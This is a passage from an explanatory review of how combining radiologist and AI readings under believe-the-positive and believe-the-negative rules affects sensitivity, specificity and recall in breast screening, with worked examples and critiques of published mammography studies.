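The correction needs two numbers, one for each true status. Let cov₊ be the share of diseased cases that both readers detect, minus the share expected under independence, Se₁ × Se₂. Let cov₋ be the share of healthy cases that both correctly call negative, minus Sp₁ × Sp₂. These are covariances, and both are zero if errors are independent. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a gut infection in sheep, gives the resulting formulas:

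| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂) − cov₊ | Sp₁ × Sp₂ + cov₋ |
| AND | Se₁ × Se₂ + cov₊ | 1 − (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) − cov₋ |

The diseased cases that both readers detect cannot outnumber those the less sensitive reader detects, so cov₊ is at most the lower sensitivity minus the product of the two sensitivities. The same limit applies to cov₋, with specificities in place of sensitivities. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014) used half of this maximum to represent moderate dependence.

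Take the mammography test set from the previous section in which the radiologists had a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.8%, and the AI had 72.3% and 70.0%. With these four numbers fixed, cov₊ can rise to 0.171 and cov₋ to 0.162. The rules then perform as follows:

| Dependence | OR sensitivity | OR specificity | AND sensitivity | AND specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 53.8% | 55.2% | 93.0% |
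| Moderate in both groups | 84.9% | 61.9% | 63.7% | 84.9% |
| Maximal in both groups | 76.3% | 70.0% | 72.3% | 76.8% |
| Maximal among cancers only | 76.3% | 53.8% | 72.3% | 93.0% |
| Maximal among healthy cases only | 93.4% | 70.0% | 55.2% | 76.8% |

Each reader's performance is the same in every row. The OR rule detects between 76% and 93% of the cancers, and the AND rule between 55% and 72%, depending only on which cases each reader gets wrong.

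### Why diverse errors are not always better

As the last two rows of the table show, the OR rule does best when the readers miss different cancers but raise false alarms on the same healthy women, while the AND rule does best when they miss the same cancers but raise false alarms on different healthy women. Both results contradict the common intuition that two readers make a better pair the less their errors overlap.

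Suppose two readers each miss one cancer. If it is the same cancer, both rules miss it. If they miss different cancers, the OR rule misses neither and the AND rule misses both. Now suppose each reader raises one false alarm. If both false alarms are on the same woman, both rules recall her. If they are on different women, the OR rule recalls both women and the AND rule recalls neither. Missing different cancers therefore helps the OR rule and hurts the AND rule, while raising false alarms on different women does the opposite.

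Fanshawe and colleagues consider two tests that always give opposite results. The OR rule would then call everyone positive and the AND rule would call everyone negative, so both rules would be useless. No pair of good readers could behave like this, since their sensitivities would have to add up to 100% and their specificities too, but the example shows that diversity can undermine both rules when it extends to people with and without the disease.

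In the repeated stool test for bowel cancer, the shared miss kept an OR rule from improving sensitivity, but shared false alarms reduced its loss of specificity. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 had a false alarm on the first test and 111 on the second. If these had been independent, about 229 patients would have had at least one, but only 177 did.

The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, combines the two effects into one number. Dependence changes the AND rule's index by cov₊ − cov₋ and the OR rule's by cov₋ − cov₊, so neither index changes when the two covariances are equal. In the example, the radiologists alone have an index of 0.53. With independent errors, the index is lower under both rules, at 0.47 for OR and 0.48 for AND. If dependence is maximal among cancers and absent among healthy cases, the AND rule's index rises to 0.65. In the reverse case,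 the OR rule's index rises to 0.63.

The index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. With the costs from the previous section and a prevalence π, dependence makes the AND rule cheaper when

π × C_FN × cov₊ > (1 − π) × C_FP × cov₋,

and makes the OR rule cheaper when the inequality is reversed. If 1% of women have cancer and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a given covariance among healthy women counts about five times as much as the same covariance among women with cancer.

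The intuition is still partly right. When Ling and colleagues simulated pairs of tests with moderate positive dependence among both sick and healthy patients, the second test added less than it did when the tests were independent. They measured how much the second result improved each patient's estimated probability of disease, which is broader than the performance of one rule. When readers resemble each other on both sick and healthy patients, the second reading tends to repeat the first. Dependence that differs between the two groups can help if the rule suits it.

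### From single thresholds to whole curves

The formulas so far apply to yes/no calls. When both tests produce scores, each pair of thresholds gives a different combined sensitivity and specificity. *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy of a sequence of tests* (2003) represented these combinations as a surface rather than a curve, focusing on the OR rule and on repeated blood tests for prostate cancer.

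McClish, Wilk and Schubert (2019), in *Choosing between the BP and BN sequential strategies*, compared the OR rule, the AND rule and single tests at their best thresholds. One of the two rules had the highest Youden index in about 75% of the scenarios, with each rule winning about half the time. The AND rule tended to win when the first test's scores varied much more among healthy people than among sick people, and the OR rule when they varied much less. This is probably because a wide spread among healthy people produces more unusually high scores, which a second test can overrule, while a wide spread among sick people leaves more of them below the cutoff, where a second test can still detect them. When accuracy did not settle the choice, McClish and colleagues compared costs, and low prevalence favoured the AND rule.

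A hospital usually cannot search for the best pair of thresholds, because it buys an AI with a set threshold and its radiologists have their own habits of calling women back. In April 2026, Mastrianni and colleagues published a theory for this situation. They hold the AI's threshold fixed and vary the radiologist's, which produces one ROC curve for each rule. They call the AND rule "rule-out", because an AI-negative case needs no radiologist, and the OR rule "rule-in", because an AI-positive case is positive whatever the radiologist thinks.

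The AI's fixed threshold limits the false-positive rates that each curve can cover. If the AI flags 55% of healthy women, an AND rule can flag at most 55% of them, and if the AI flags 5%, an OR rule must flag at least 5%. The investigators therefore compare areas under the curves only over the false-positive rates that a rule can reach.

Copulas can vary the dependence between the radiologist and the AI without changing either reader's ROC curve. The method first converts each score into a percentile among cases with the same true status, so a cancer at the AI's 90th percentile has a higher AI suspicion score than 90% of other cancers. A copula is a formula for how often each pair of percentiles occurs together, and changing its parameter makes the two readers rank the cases more or less alike. Copulas also differ in how they link extreme scores. In a Gaussian copula the link between the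 readers fades at the extremes, whereas some other types can tie the highest or lowest scores together.

Mastrianni and colleagues prove that, under the AND rule, the area under the curve grows as the correlation between the two readings rises among diseased cases and as it falls among healthy cases. They also prove that both effects are reversed under the OR rule. They credit Shen (2008), who studied the same two rules with continuous tests, with noting the effects of correlation earlier. Their own proofs cover several families of copulas, and any copula in which dependence rises steadily with its parameter.

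The proof for the AND rule follows the same logic as the yes/no formulas. Fix both thresholds and raise the correlation among cancers. More cancers now score above both thresholds, so sensitivity rises. The false-positive rate depends only on healthy women, so it stays where it was, and every point on the curve moves up. Raising the correlation among healthy women moves every point to the right instead, towards more false alarms. The theorem for the OR rule follows because the two rules' sensitivities always have the same sum, as do their false-positive rates. (One sentence in the paper describes rule-in as requiring both tests to be positive, but the formula correctly requires only one.)

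Some proposed systems use both rules at once, with a low AI threshold for ruling women out and a high one for ruling them in. Correlation then has opposite effects on the two parts, and neither theorem covers the combination.

### Three mammography datasets

Mastrianni and colleagues tested the theory on recorded readings from the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands. In all three datasets, the radiologists' assessments and the AI's scores were more strongly correlated among cancers than among healthy cases, which favours the AND rule.

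| Dataset | With cancer | Without cancer | Correlation, with cancer | Correlation, without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED (Atlanta) | 119 images | 271 images | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| CSAW-CC (Stockholm) | 873 women | 7,850 women | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Radboud (Netherlands) | 75 women | 75 women | 0.45 | 0.29 |

EMBED is the source of the worked example above. Its AI was an open algorithm that had come second in a 2023 competition, and it was weaker than the radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.79 compared with 0.85. The investigators applied the AND rule to the recorded readings at several AI thresholds. The independence formula underestimated its sensitivity, while its specificity was almost exactly as predicted:

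| AI sensitivity and specificity | AND rule if independent | AND rule as observed |
|---|---|---|
| 72.3% and 70.0% | 55.2% and 93.0% | 62.2% and 93.4% |
| 85.0% and 50.0% | 64.9% and 88.4% | 69.7% and 88.2% |

At the first threshold, the AND rule detected about eight more of the 119 cancerous images than expected if errors were independent. Its Youden index was 0.56, slightly above the radiologists' 0.53, whereas independent errors would have put it below theirs, at 0.48. Three types of copula, each using the measured correlations, gave results close to those observed.

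The modelled AND curves also lay above the radiologists' own curve at false-positive rates from 0 to about 15%. This part of the finding is less certain because the radiologists' decisions provided only one point, at a false-positive rate of 23%, and the investigators drew the rest of the curve by assuming it had the same shape as the AI's.

In CSAW-CC, a commercial AI was the stronger reader, with an area under the curve of 0.91 compared with 0.85 for the radiologists. When the AI's threshold was set to flag only 20% of healthy women, the AND rule was more sensitive than either reader alone at false-positive rates between 3% and 20%. When the threshold was set to flag 60% or 80%, the rule was still more sensitive than the radiologists but generally less sensitive than the AI. At these lenient thresholds the AI removes few cases, so the combined curve stays close to the radiologists' curve.

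Because the radiologist's and the AI's readings were strongly correlated among cancers, letting the AI rule women out caused few additional missed cancers in this dataset. With a threshold that excluded half of the healthy women, specificity rose by 4 to 7 percentage points in the four density groups. Sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 points, with one additional missed cancer in each of the two middle groups. The radiologist had also missed nearly all the cancers that the AI ruled out. The definition of a positive case may have contributed to this, because it included cancers found up to two years after the examination, some of which may not have been visible on the original image.

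The Radboud data came from a study in which 12 radiologists scored each mammogram from 0 to 100, so the radiologist's curve did not have to be inferred from a single point. Mastrianni and colleagues used the radiologist with the sixth-highest area under the curve, 0.93, and modelled the AND rule, the OR rule and the two together. The AI was much more accurate than this radiologist. Every version beat the radiologist but none beat the AI alone, so a hospital with that AI and that radiologist would have gained no accuracy by combining their readings.

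Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that a joint rule can outperform both the radiologist and the AI when the two are closely matched, but may improve only on the radiologist when the AI is much more accurate. The AI's threshold matters as well, since the same two readers produced both outcomes in CSAW-CC at different thresholds.

All of these results come from recombining readings that radiologists made without AI filtering, so they assume that radiologists would keep the same threshold if an AI had already removed the least suspicious cases. Mastrianni and colleagues consider this unlikely, because radiologists are known to adjust their thresholds when the share of cancers changes. They present the whole curve as a range of points at which radiologists might operate.

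### Estimating dependence from paired data

Measuring dependence requires both readers to judge the same cases, without seeing each other's calls, and a trustworthy diagnosis for every case. The next step is to count the four combinations of calls, separately for diseased and healthy cases. For the 176 bleeds in the head CT study, the counts are:

| | AI detected | AI missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist detected | 142 | 10 |
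| Radiologist missed | 17 | 7 |

The radiologist's sensitivity was 86.4% and the AI's was 90.3%, so independence predicts that both would detect 78.0% of the bleeds. They both detected 142 of 176, or 80.7%, which makes cov₊ about 0.027, a third of its maximum. Putting this into the OR formula gives a sensitivity of 96.0% instead of 98.7%. *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* gives the formula that turns a covariance into a correlation:

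ρ₊ = cov₊ / √(Se₁ × (1 − Se₁) × Se₂ × (1 − Se₂)).

Here ρ₊ is 0.26. The same calculation with specificities gives the correlation among healthy cases, but it needs a count of the false alarms that the readers shared.

Pooling diseased and healthy cases makes the two readers' errors look more correlated than they are. In the chest X-ray study, the correlation between the readers' calls was 0.41 across all 7,360 judgments, but −0.01 when the finding was present and 0.05 when it was absent. The pooled figure is high only because both readers tend to call real findings positive, as any two competent readers do. The correlation also depends on the thresholds, so a hospital that changes the AI's threshold has to measure it again.

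Small numbers of diseased cases are a harder problem to solve. In the stool test data, which included ten cancers, Fanshawe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between the two tests among patients with cancer. If the second test had detected the one cancer that both missed, the correlation would have been −0.11. In the head CT study, two more shared misses would have raised the correlation to 0.37, and two fewer would have lowered it to 0.15, with each reader's total unchanged. Screening programmes have plenty of healthy women to estimate cov₋ from, but they need very many examinations to estimate cov₊ well.

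Routine data may lack some of the necessary counts. If an AI rules women out automatically, no radiologist reads their images, so nobody learns which of the cancers missed by the AI the radiologist would also have missed. If only women with a positive reading have further tests, the cancers that both readers missed remain unknown. Statistical models can estimate dependence without a reliable diagnosis, but only with outside assumptions. Two yes/no readings provide three independent pieces of information, while the model of Ling and colleagues has seven unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities, two specificities and two covariances), so it needs prior information on at least four of them.

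Published studies often report each reader's accuracy but not how often both readers err on the same case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require this information, and manufacturers of diagnostic tests typically do not report dependence between tests either. When only the separate accuracies are available, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend recalculating a rule's performance across the whole range of covariances that those accuracies allow. They recommend that new studies publish the joint counts of both tests' results, split by true diagnosis.

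## Believe-the-positive in breast screening

The OR rule has been tested mainly in breast screening, partly because many European programmes already use a version of it with two radiologists. Each reads the mammogram separately, and if either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting or an arbiter usually decides whether to recall the woman. An AI can replace the second radiologist without changing the rest of the process. Programmes also keep the separate readings and can link them to later diagnoses, so researchers can work out what a different rule would have done. The practical motive is a staff shortage. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and cite a forecast of 40% by 2028.

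Believing the positive adds false alarms, which is a particular problem in screening because few of the women have cancer. In European programmes that screen every two years, the share is typically 0.5%, according to Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues found that pairs of radiologists working without AI recalled 38.3 women and detected 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened, so about one recalled woman in seven had cancer. American programmes, which normally use one reader, recall 9% to 10% of women, and only 4% to 5% of those recalled have cancer, according to *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*.

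Each percentage point of specificity a rule loses adds about 10 recalls per 1,000 women, nearly twice the number of cancers the German radiologists detected. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* lists anxiety, biopsies of harmless tissue and unnecessary treatment among the harms of false positives. It also cites an American cost estimate of $4 billion a year for women aged 40 to 59, which includes treating cancers that would never have caused harm.

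A woman is "flagged" here if at least one reader calls her mammogram positive, and "recalled" if the programme calls her back. In ordinary double reading, the consensus meeting clears many flagged women, while a pure OR rule recalls them all.

### An early result from Stockholm

Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020), in *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, tested three products on the mammograms of 8,805 women, 739 of whom had cancer diagnosed at screening or within the next 12 months. They set each AI's threshold so that its specificity matched the first radiologists' average of 96.6%. The best AI detected 81.9% of the cancers and the other two about 67%. The first radiologists detected 77.4% and the second radiologists 80.1%.

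An OR rule over the first radiologist and the best AI had a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 93.0%. It detected more cancers than the combination of the first and second radiologists. If the radiologist's and AI's errors had been independent, sensitivity would have been 95.9% and specificity 93.3%. The rule produced all the extra false alarms expected under independence but only about 60% of the extra detections. This kind of dependence between errors is unfavourable for an OR rule, and Mastrianni and colleagues also found it in their three mammography datasets.

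The sample also understates how many false alarms the rule would produce in practice for each extra cancer detected, because 8% of the women had cancer. Adding the AI's positive calls to the first radiologist's produced about 83 more detections and 290 more false alarms, or 3.5 false alarms per extra cancer. If 0.5% of women had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 64 false alarms per extra cancer.

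### A consecutive series from Germany

Heywang-Köbrunner, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Use of novel artificial intelligence computer-assisted detection (AI-CAD) for screening mammography*, avoided this problem by using 17,884 consecutive mammograms from 2018. Screening had detected 114 cancers, and a cancer registry supplied 17 interval cancers, diagnosed between screening rounds. The investigators counted the AI as positive if its score exceeded 30 out of 100. For cancers, the AI also had to have marked the right lesion.

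| Called positive by | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 77.1% | 91.7% |
| Second radiologist | 78.6% | 91.6% |
| AI | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Either radiologist | about 88% | about 87% |
| One radiologist or the AI | about 88% | about 75% |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI roughly doubled the false alarms without changing the number of cancers detected. In the counts that Sossavi and colleagues extracted, both pairs of readers detected 115 cancers, but the radiologist and AI flagged 4,551 women (25.45%), compared with 2,390 (13.36%) for two radiologists.

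The 25.45% recall rate comes from a pure OR rule. It is an upper limit for a programme that keeps its consensus meeting, because the study did not simulate one. The 13.36% figure also appears to be an upper limit, since it matches the 87% specificity of the two radiologists' combined calls before any meeting had dismissed the weaker ones. The study therefore compares one OR rule with another. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the high rates to the local population, which included many women with dense breasts or subtle cancers and some whom the programme had to recall, for example because of a lump. The missing consensus meeting probably explains much of the rest.

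Most of the difference between the two rules comes from the AI's threshold, which was the manufacturer's default. At that threshold the AI flagged about 20% of the women without cancer, and the OR rule would recall all of them even if the radiologist recalled none of them.

In these readings, the AI's misses overlapped with a radiologist's about as much as another radiologist's did, which gives little support to the common argument that an AI reader makes different mistakes from a human. If the errors had been independent, sensitivity would have been 96% for a radiologist and the AI and 95% for the two radiologists, but both pairs reached about 88%. The AI also added little on the interval cancers. It scored four of the 17 above 30, and only two of those had an AI mark in the part of the breast where the cancer later appeared.

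### A simulation from Turkey with three scenarios

*Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* (Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more favourable result from ten years of screening in a district of Istanbul. Two radiologists, with a third for disagreements, had detected 68 of the 105 cancers in the data. Another 29 were interval cancers, and doctors diagnosed the remaining eight within 30 days of a negative mammogram.

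An outdated archive had lost most of the programme's images, so the investigators drew repeatedly from the surviving healthy mammograms until cancers made up 5.7 in 1,000, the programme's real rate. The resulting set had 18,421 mammograms. They then simulated three workflows:

- In scenario 1, one radiologist and the AI each read every mammogram, and a positive call from either counts.
- Scenario 2 adds a second radiologist for mammograms with an intermediate AI score, between 1 and 30.44.
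- In scenario 3, the AI dismisses mammograms that score 1 or less, and one radiologist reads the others.

The recall rates in the table are those that Sossavi and colleagues list for the study.

| Workflow | Cancers detected | Per 1,000 women | Listed recall rate | Readings by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original double reading | 68 | 3.69 | 6.34% | 36,842 |
| Scenario 1 (OR rule) | 84 | 4.56 | 6.12% | 18,421 |
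| Scenario 2 | 101 | 5.48 | 5.91% | 28,271 |
| Scenario 3 | 100 | 5.43 | 4.48% | 11,245 |

The reported recall rate cannot be right for a pure OR rule, which on these figures would detect 16 more cancers with half the human work and slightly fewer recalls. Seker and colleagues report that the AI alone was positive on 7.13% of the mammograms without cancer. With the 76 cancers it detected, it would flag about 7.5% of the simulated set. An OR rule must recall all of those women plus any whom only the radiologist flags, so the true rate is at least 18% higher than under double reading, and probably more. The rate for scenario 3 is doubtful too. Seker and colleagues give that workflow a positive predictive value of 7.2%, which with 100 detected cancers means about 1,390 positive results, or 7.5% of women.

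The detection totals in scenarios 2 and 3 appear to assume that a radiologist detects every cancer with an intermediate AI score, although the original radiologists missed 14 of those 24 cancers. The AI gave five of the 105 cancers a score of 1 or less, and scenario 3 detects exactly the other 100. Scenario 2 detects one more, which matches the one cancer among those five that the original radiologists found. If the simulated radiologists had detected only the intermediate-scoring cancers that the original radiologists found, scenario 2 would detect at most 87 cancers and scenario 3 at most 86, about the same as the OR rule.

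The OR rule's total of 84 detections, 76 by the AI and eight more by the radiologist, is more realistic. Nineteen of the AI's detections were interval or missed cancers, and counting them assumes that further tests would have found a tumour at the time.

The threshold of 30.44 also makes the AI look better than it is, because Seker and colleagues chose it to maximise the Youden index on the same mammograms they used to measure performance. A threshold chosen this way usually does worse on new cases, and even one set beforehand may need to change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI needed a new threshold when researchers deployed it at 12 British sites, because the images differed from the earlier data.

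### What the pooled estimate measures

The meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues covers 13 studies and about 1.03 million screening examinations. In six of the studies, an AI replaced one of two human readers. Across these six, the cancer detection rate was 0.98 times that of double reading (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.05) and the recall rate was 1.12 times as high (0.90 to 1.39). These figures could be mistaken for the performance of an OR rule, with no loss of detection and 12% more recalls.

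Only one of the six results comes from a pure OR rule, the German series of Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues. Seker and colleagues' study enters the pool with scenario 2, in which a second radiologist reads some of the cases. In the other four, humans settled disagreements between the radiologist and the AI, or the investigators simulated such a step. Recall ratios calculated from the counts in the meta-analysis show how much this matters:

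| Study | Decision when the AI and the radiologist disagree | Recalls relative to double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Heywang-Köbrunner (Germany) | Recall (OR rule) | 1.90 |
| Elhakim (Denmark) | Human arbitration, simulated | 1.25 |
| Sharma (UK and Hungary) | Human arbitration, simulated | 1.00 |
| Dembrower (Sweden) | Human consensus | 0.96 |
| Seker (Turkey) | Second radiologist for some cases | 0.93 |
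| Marinovich (Australia) | Human arbitration, simulated | 0.93 |

The studies differ so much that the statistical model weights them almost equally, and a plain geometric average of the six ratios is also 1.12. Without the German series, the only study with a pure OR rule, the average is 1.01. Almost all of the pooled increase in recalls therefore comes from that study, and 1.12 does not describe the effect of either a pure OR rule or the other workflows.

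### The cost of skipping the consensus meeting

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to normal double reading at six German sites. Two radiologists read each of 15,356 mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist called a case positive, or the AI gave it the top risk score of 10, both readers and a programme director discussed it at a consensus meeting. The same women can be counted before and after this meeting. The process found 115 cancers.

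The investigators then calculated how other combinations of the same readings would have performed. "One radiologist" in the table is an average of the ten who took part.

| Readers | Women flagged | Recalled after consensus | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 887 | 494 | 88 |
| AI | 1,223 | 424 | 102 |
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| One radiologist and AI | 1,848 | 704 | 110 or 111 |
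| Two radiologists and AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |

Lehnen and colleagues give both 110 and 111 for one radiologist and the AI, perhaps because an average reader produces fractions of a cancer.

With the meeting, replacing a radiologist with the AI raises recalls only from 689 to 704. A pure OR rule would recall all 1,848 flagged women, or 12.0% of those screened. Compared with normal double reading, that is 1,159 more recalls for five or six more cancers, or roughly 200 extra recalls per extra cancer. The difference in detection could also be due to chance (p = 0.3).

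The cost criterion from the earlier sections makes it possible to say when an OR rule would still be worth using. Taking 110 as the number of cancers, the counts imply the following split:

| Readings | Women | Cancers | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 262 | 80 | 31% |
| AI only | 961 | 22 | 2.3% |
| Radiologist only | 625 | 8 | 1.3% |
| Both negative | 13,508 | 5 | 0.04% |

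Of the four ways to combine these yes/no calls, the OR rule is best only if a missed cancer is at least 77 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, or about 68 times if the correct total is 111. The corresponding figure in the chest X-ray study was 2.1, mainly because prevalence there was 17%, whereas only 0.75% of the screened women had a detected cancer.

An AI reading adds even less after two radiologists have called a mammogram normal. Of the 861 women whom only the AI flagged, 10 had cancer, or 1.2%. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Scotland. The AI flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women whom double reading had not recalled. Human reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Recalling all 1,345 would have raised the recall rate from 4.5% to about 17% and required 122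 additional recalls, instead of five, for each additional cancer found. The 11 cancers amount to 0.8% of the flagged group, less than the 1.1% found among all the women in the study. Some of the 1,290 women whom the reviewers dismissed may also have cancer, but the investigators did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to know.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, at least one of three readers (two radiologists and an AI) flagged 5,489 of 54,991 women, and consensus discussion reduced this to 1,348 recalls, Radiology Business reported in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. A pure believe-the-positive rule would have recalled 10.0% of the women instead of 2.5%.

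### Cancers that appear after the screening round

Lehnen and colleagues counted only cancers that their own process detected, so the three readers together have a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The total leaves out cancers that all three readers missed, which makes every combination look more sensitive than it is. It also leaves out cancers that the consensus meeting wrongly dismissed. This could hide part of the benefit of an OR rule, which would have sent those women for tests.

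The British study by Warren and colleagues is better suited to this question because it has 39 months of follow-up. Its results before arbitration show how a pure OR rule performs for both pairs of readers, split by when doctors found the cancer.

| | Two human readers | One human reader or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at the original screening (352) | 100% | 99.1% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 32.4% |
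| Cancers detected at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 88.2% |

Replacing a human reader with the AI gains nothing if only cancers from the original screening are counted, because the human readers had detected all of those cancers. When later cancers are included, the OR rule with an AI flags about 70 more women with cancer and about 1,400 more without it. That is about 20 extra false alarms per extra cancer, far fewer than in the German study. Recalls would rise from about 9.4% of women to 12.7%.

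However, some of the 70 cancers counted as detected might still have been missed in practice. The AI on its own flagged 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of those found at the next screening, but it marked the right place in only 16% and 15%. A woman recalled because of a mark on healthy tissue might have been given a normal result. Even if the AI marked the right place, a tumour diagnosed three years later may have been too small for further tests to confirm.

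The two studies found similar specificities, although they used different AI products in different countries. Lehnen and colleagues' counts imply a specificity of 88.6% if a positive from either one radiologist or the AI counts, and 91.5% for two radiologists, both within half a percentage point of the British figures. The 75% in Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues' series therefore seems to result from a lenient threshold. Even at 88% specificity, an OR rule without review would recall about three times as many women as German double reading does.

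### Which cancers the AI adds and which it misses

The number of extra cancers matters less if they are mostly slow-growing. Lehnen and colleagues recorded the type of every cancer that only the AI detected and every one that it missed:

| | Detected only by the AI | Missed by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 10 | 13 |
| Not yet invasive (ductal carcinoma in situ) | 1 | 2 |
| Invasive, Luminal-A-like | 9 | 6 |
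| Invasive, triple-negative | 0 | 4 |
| Invasive, other | 0 | 1 |

All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were Luminal-A-like, a type that responds to hormones and tends to grow slowly because its cells divide at a low rate. None was triple-negative, a type that lacks the three receptors targeted by several breast cancer drugs and tends to be aggressive. Five of the nine were a centimetre or less across. Four were purely lobular, a type that often distorts the surrounding tissue without forming a clear lump. The AI detected 13 of the 14 lobular cancers in the study, while the average radiologist detected seven.

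The AI was weaker on triple-negative cancers, detecting eight of 12, compared with about ten for the average radiologist. A lower threshold would not have helped much, because three of the four it missed had risk scores of 7, 6 and 2, well below the cutoff of 10. Lehnen and colleagues estimated that a modified cutoff, which includes some cases with a score of 9 and excludes some with faint calcifications, would let the AI detect five more cancers but flag 1,759 women instead of 1,223.

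Two radiologists together detected all 13 cancers that the AI missed. Under an OR rule with one radiologist, only that radiologist could catch these cancers, and on average would have caught eight or nine of them. Lehnen and colleagues also raise the possibility of overdiagnosis, meaning that some of the slow-growing cancers that only the AI detected might never have harmed the woman. If so, the rule would miss a few dangerous cancers in exchange for finding a larger number of less dangerous ones.

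The difference between the AI and the average radiologist could easily be chance, because there were only 12 triple-negative cancers, and Lehnen and colleagues call these findings descriptive. They point out that MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden that used a version of the same AI, found more cancers of both the slow-growing and the more aggressive types. But MASAI did not test a believe-the-positive rule, because the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists could see its output.

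## Believe-the-negative and automatic rule-out

A hospital can apply the AND rule in parallel, with the human and the AI both reading every case. It can also apply the rule in series, where the AI reads first and dismisses every case it calls negative, and a human reads only the rest. Researchers call the serial form automatic rule-out or gatekeeper triage, or autonomous reporting when the software also issues the normal result.

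Both forms give the same decisions if the radiologist would make the same call on each mammogram under either arrangement, because a negative call from the AI makes the final decision negative in both.

The parallel form saves no human readings. The serial form can save most of them, but no radiologist reads the cases that the AI dismisses. The hospital may later learn from a cancer registry that the AI missed a tumour, but not whether a radiologist would have caught it. Most research on the serial form therefore uses data from parallel reading, in which radiologists read every case. The investigators then ignore the radiologists' calls on the cases that the AI would have dismissed.

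A human can also read first and pass only the positive cases to the AI. This saves AI readings, which cost very little, but does nothing about a shortage of radiologists because they still read every case.

### How many cases the AI dismisses

The AI dismisses the healthy cases that it correctly calls negative and the diseased cases that it misses. With prevalence p and the AI's sensitivity Se and specificity Sp,

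share dismissed = (1 − p) × Sp + p × (1 − Se).

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening, 0.6% of them have cancer, and the AI's threshold gives it a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. The share of women with a negative AI reading is then 0.994 × 0.60 + 0.006 × 0.05 = 59.67%.

| | With cancer | Without cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |
| Dismissed by the AI | 30 | 59,640 | 59,670 |
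| Left for the radiologist | 570 | 39,760 | 40,330 |

The rule saves 59,670 readings, or twice as many in a programme with two radiologists per mammogram. It loses at most 30 cancers, and a cancer counts as lost only if the radiologist would have detected it. A radiologist with a sensitivity of 80% would have detected 24 of the 30 if their errors were independent of the AI's. If the radiologist would have missed all 30, the rule loses none.

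At low prevalence, the share dismissed nearly equals the AI's specificity, as Mastrianni and colleagues note, so it contains almost no information about safety. An AI with the same specificity but a sensitivity of 50% would dismiss 300 cancers instead of 30, yet the share dismissed would rise only from 59.67% to 59.94%.

The miss rate among dismissed women is also a poor guide. In the example, only about one in 2,000 dismissed women (0.05%) has cancer, but the rule dismisses 5% of all women with cancer.

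### Simulations with mammograms

Yala and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of the serial form in *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms*. They trained an AI on American screening data and set the cutoff as high as they could without dismissing any cancer that radiologists had detected in a separate validation set. They then applied the AI to 26,540 new mammograms, treated the dismissed ones as negative and kept the radiologists' original calls on the rest.

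The AI removed 19.3% of the readings, according to AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise for reducing mammography workload*. The cancer detection rate went from 6.52 to 6.48 per 1,000, and the recall rate fell from 7.15% to 6.43%. In this test set, that is one lost cancer and about 190 fewer recalls. The cutoff lost no cancers in the validation set but lost one in new data, although one case is not enough to estimate the true rate reliably.

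Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2022), in *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, used a more aggressive cutoff. Tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in slices, detects more cancers than ordinary mammograms but takes up to twice as long to read. In a trial in Malmö, Sweden, 14,772 women had both kinds of examination, and pairs of radiologists read each kind separately. The researchers estimated what would have happened if a commercial AI had dismissed the tomosynthesis examinations with the lowest scores. Their counts at different cutoffs show that cancers are missed at a rising rate as more examinations are dismissed. The last column covers only the additional examinations dismissed since the row above.

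| AI dismisses scores up to | Examinations dismissed | Screen-detected cancers dismissed (of 135) | False-positive recalls avoided (of 404) | Cancers per 1,000 added examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3 | 52 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 49% | 7 | 111 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 70% | 13 | 194 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 85% | 23 | 272 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 96% | 51 | 356 | 16 |

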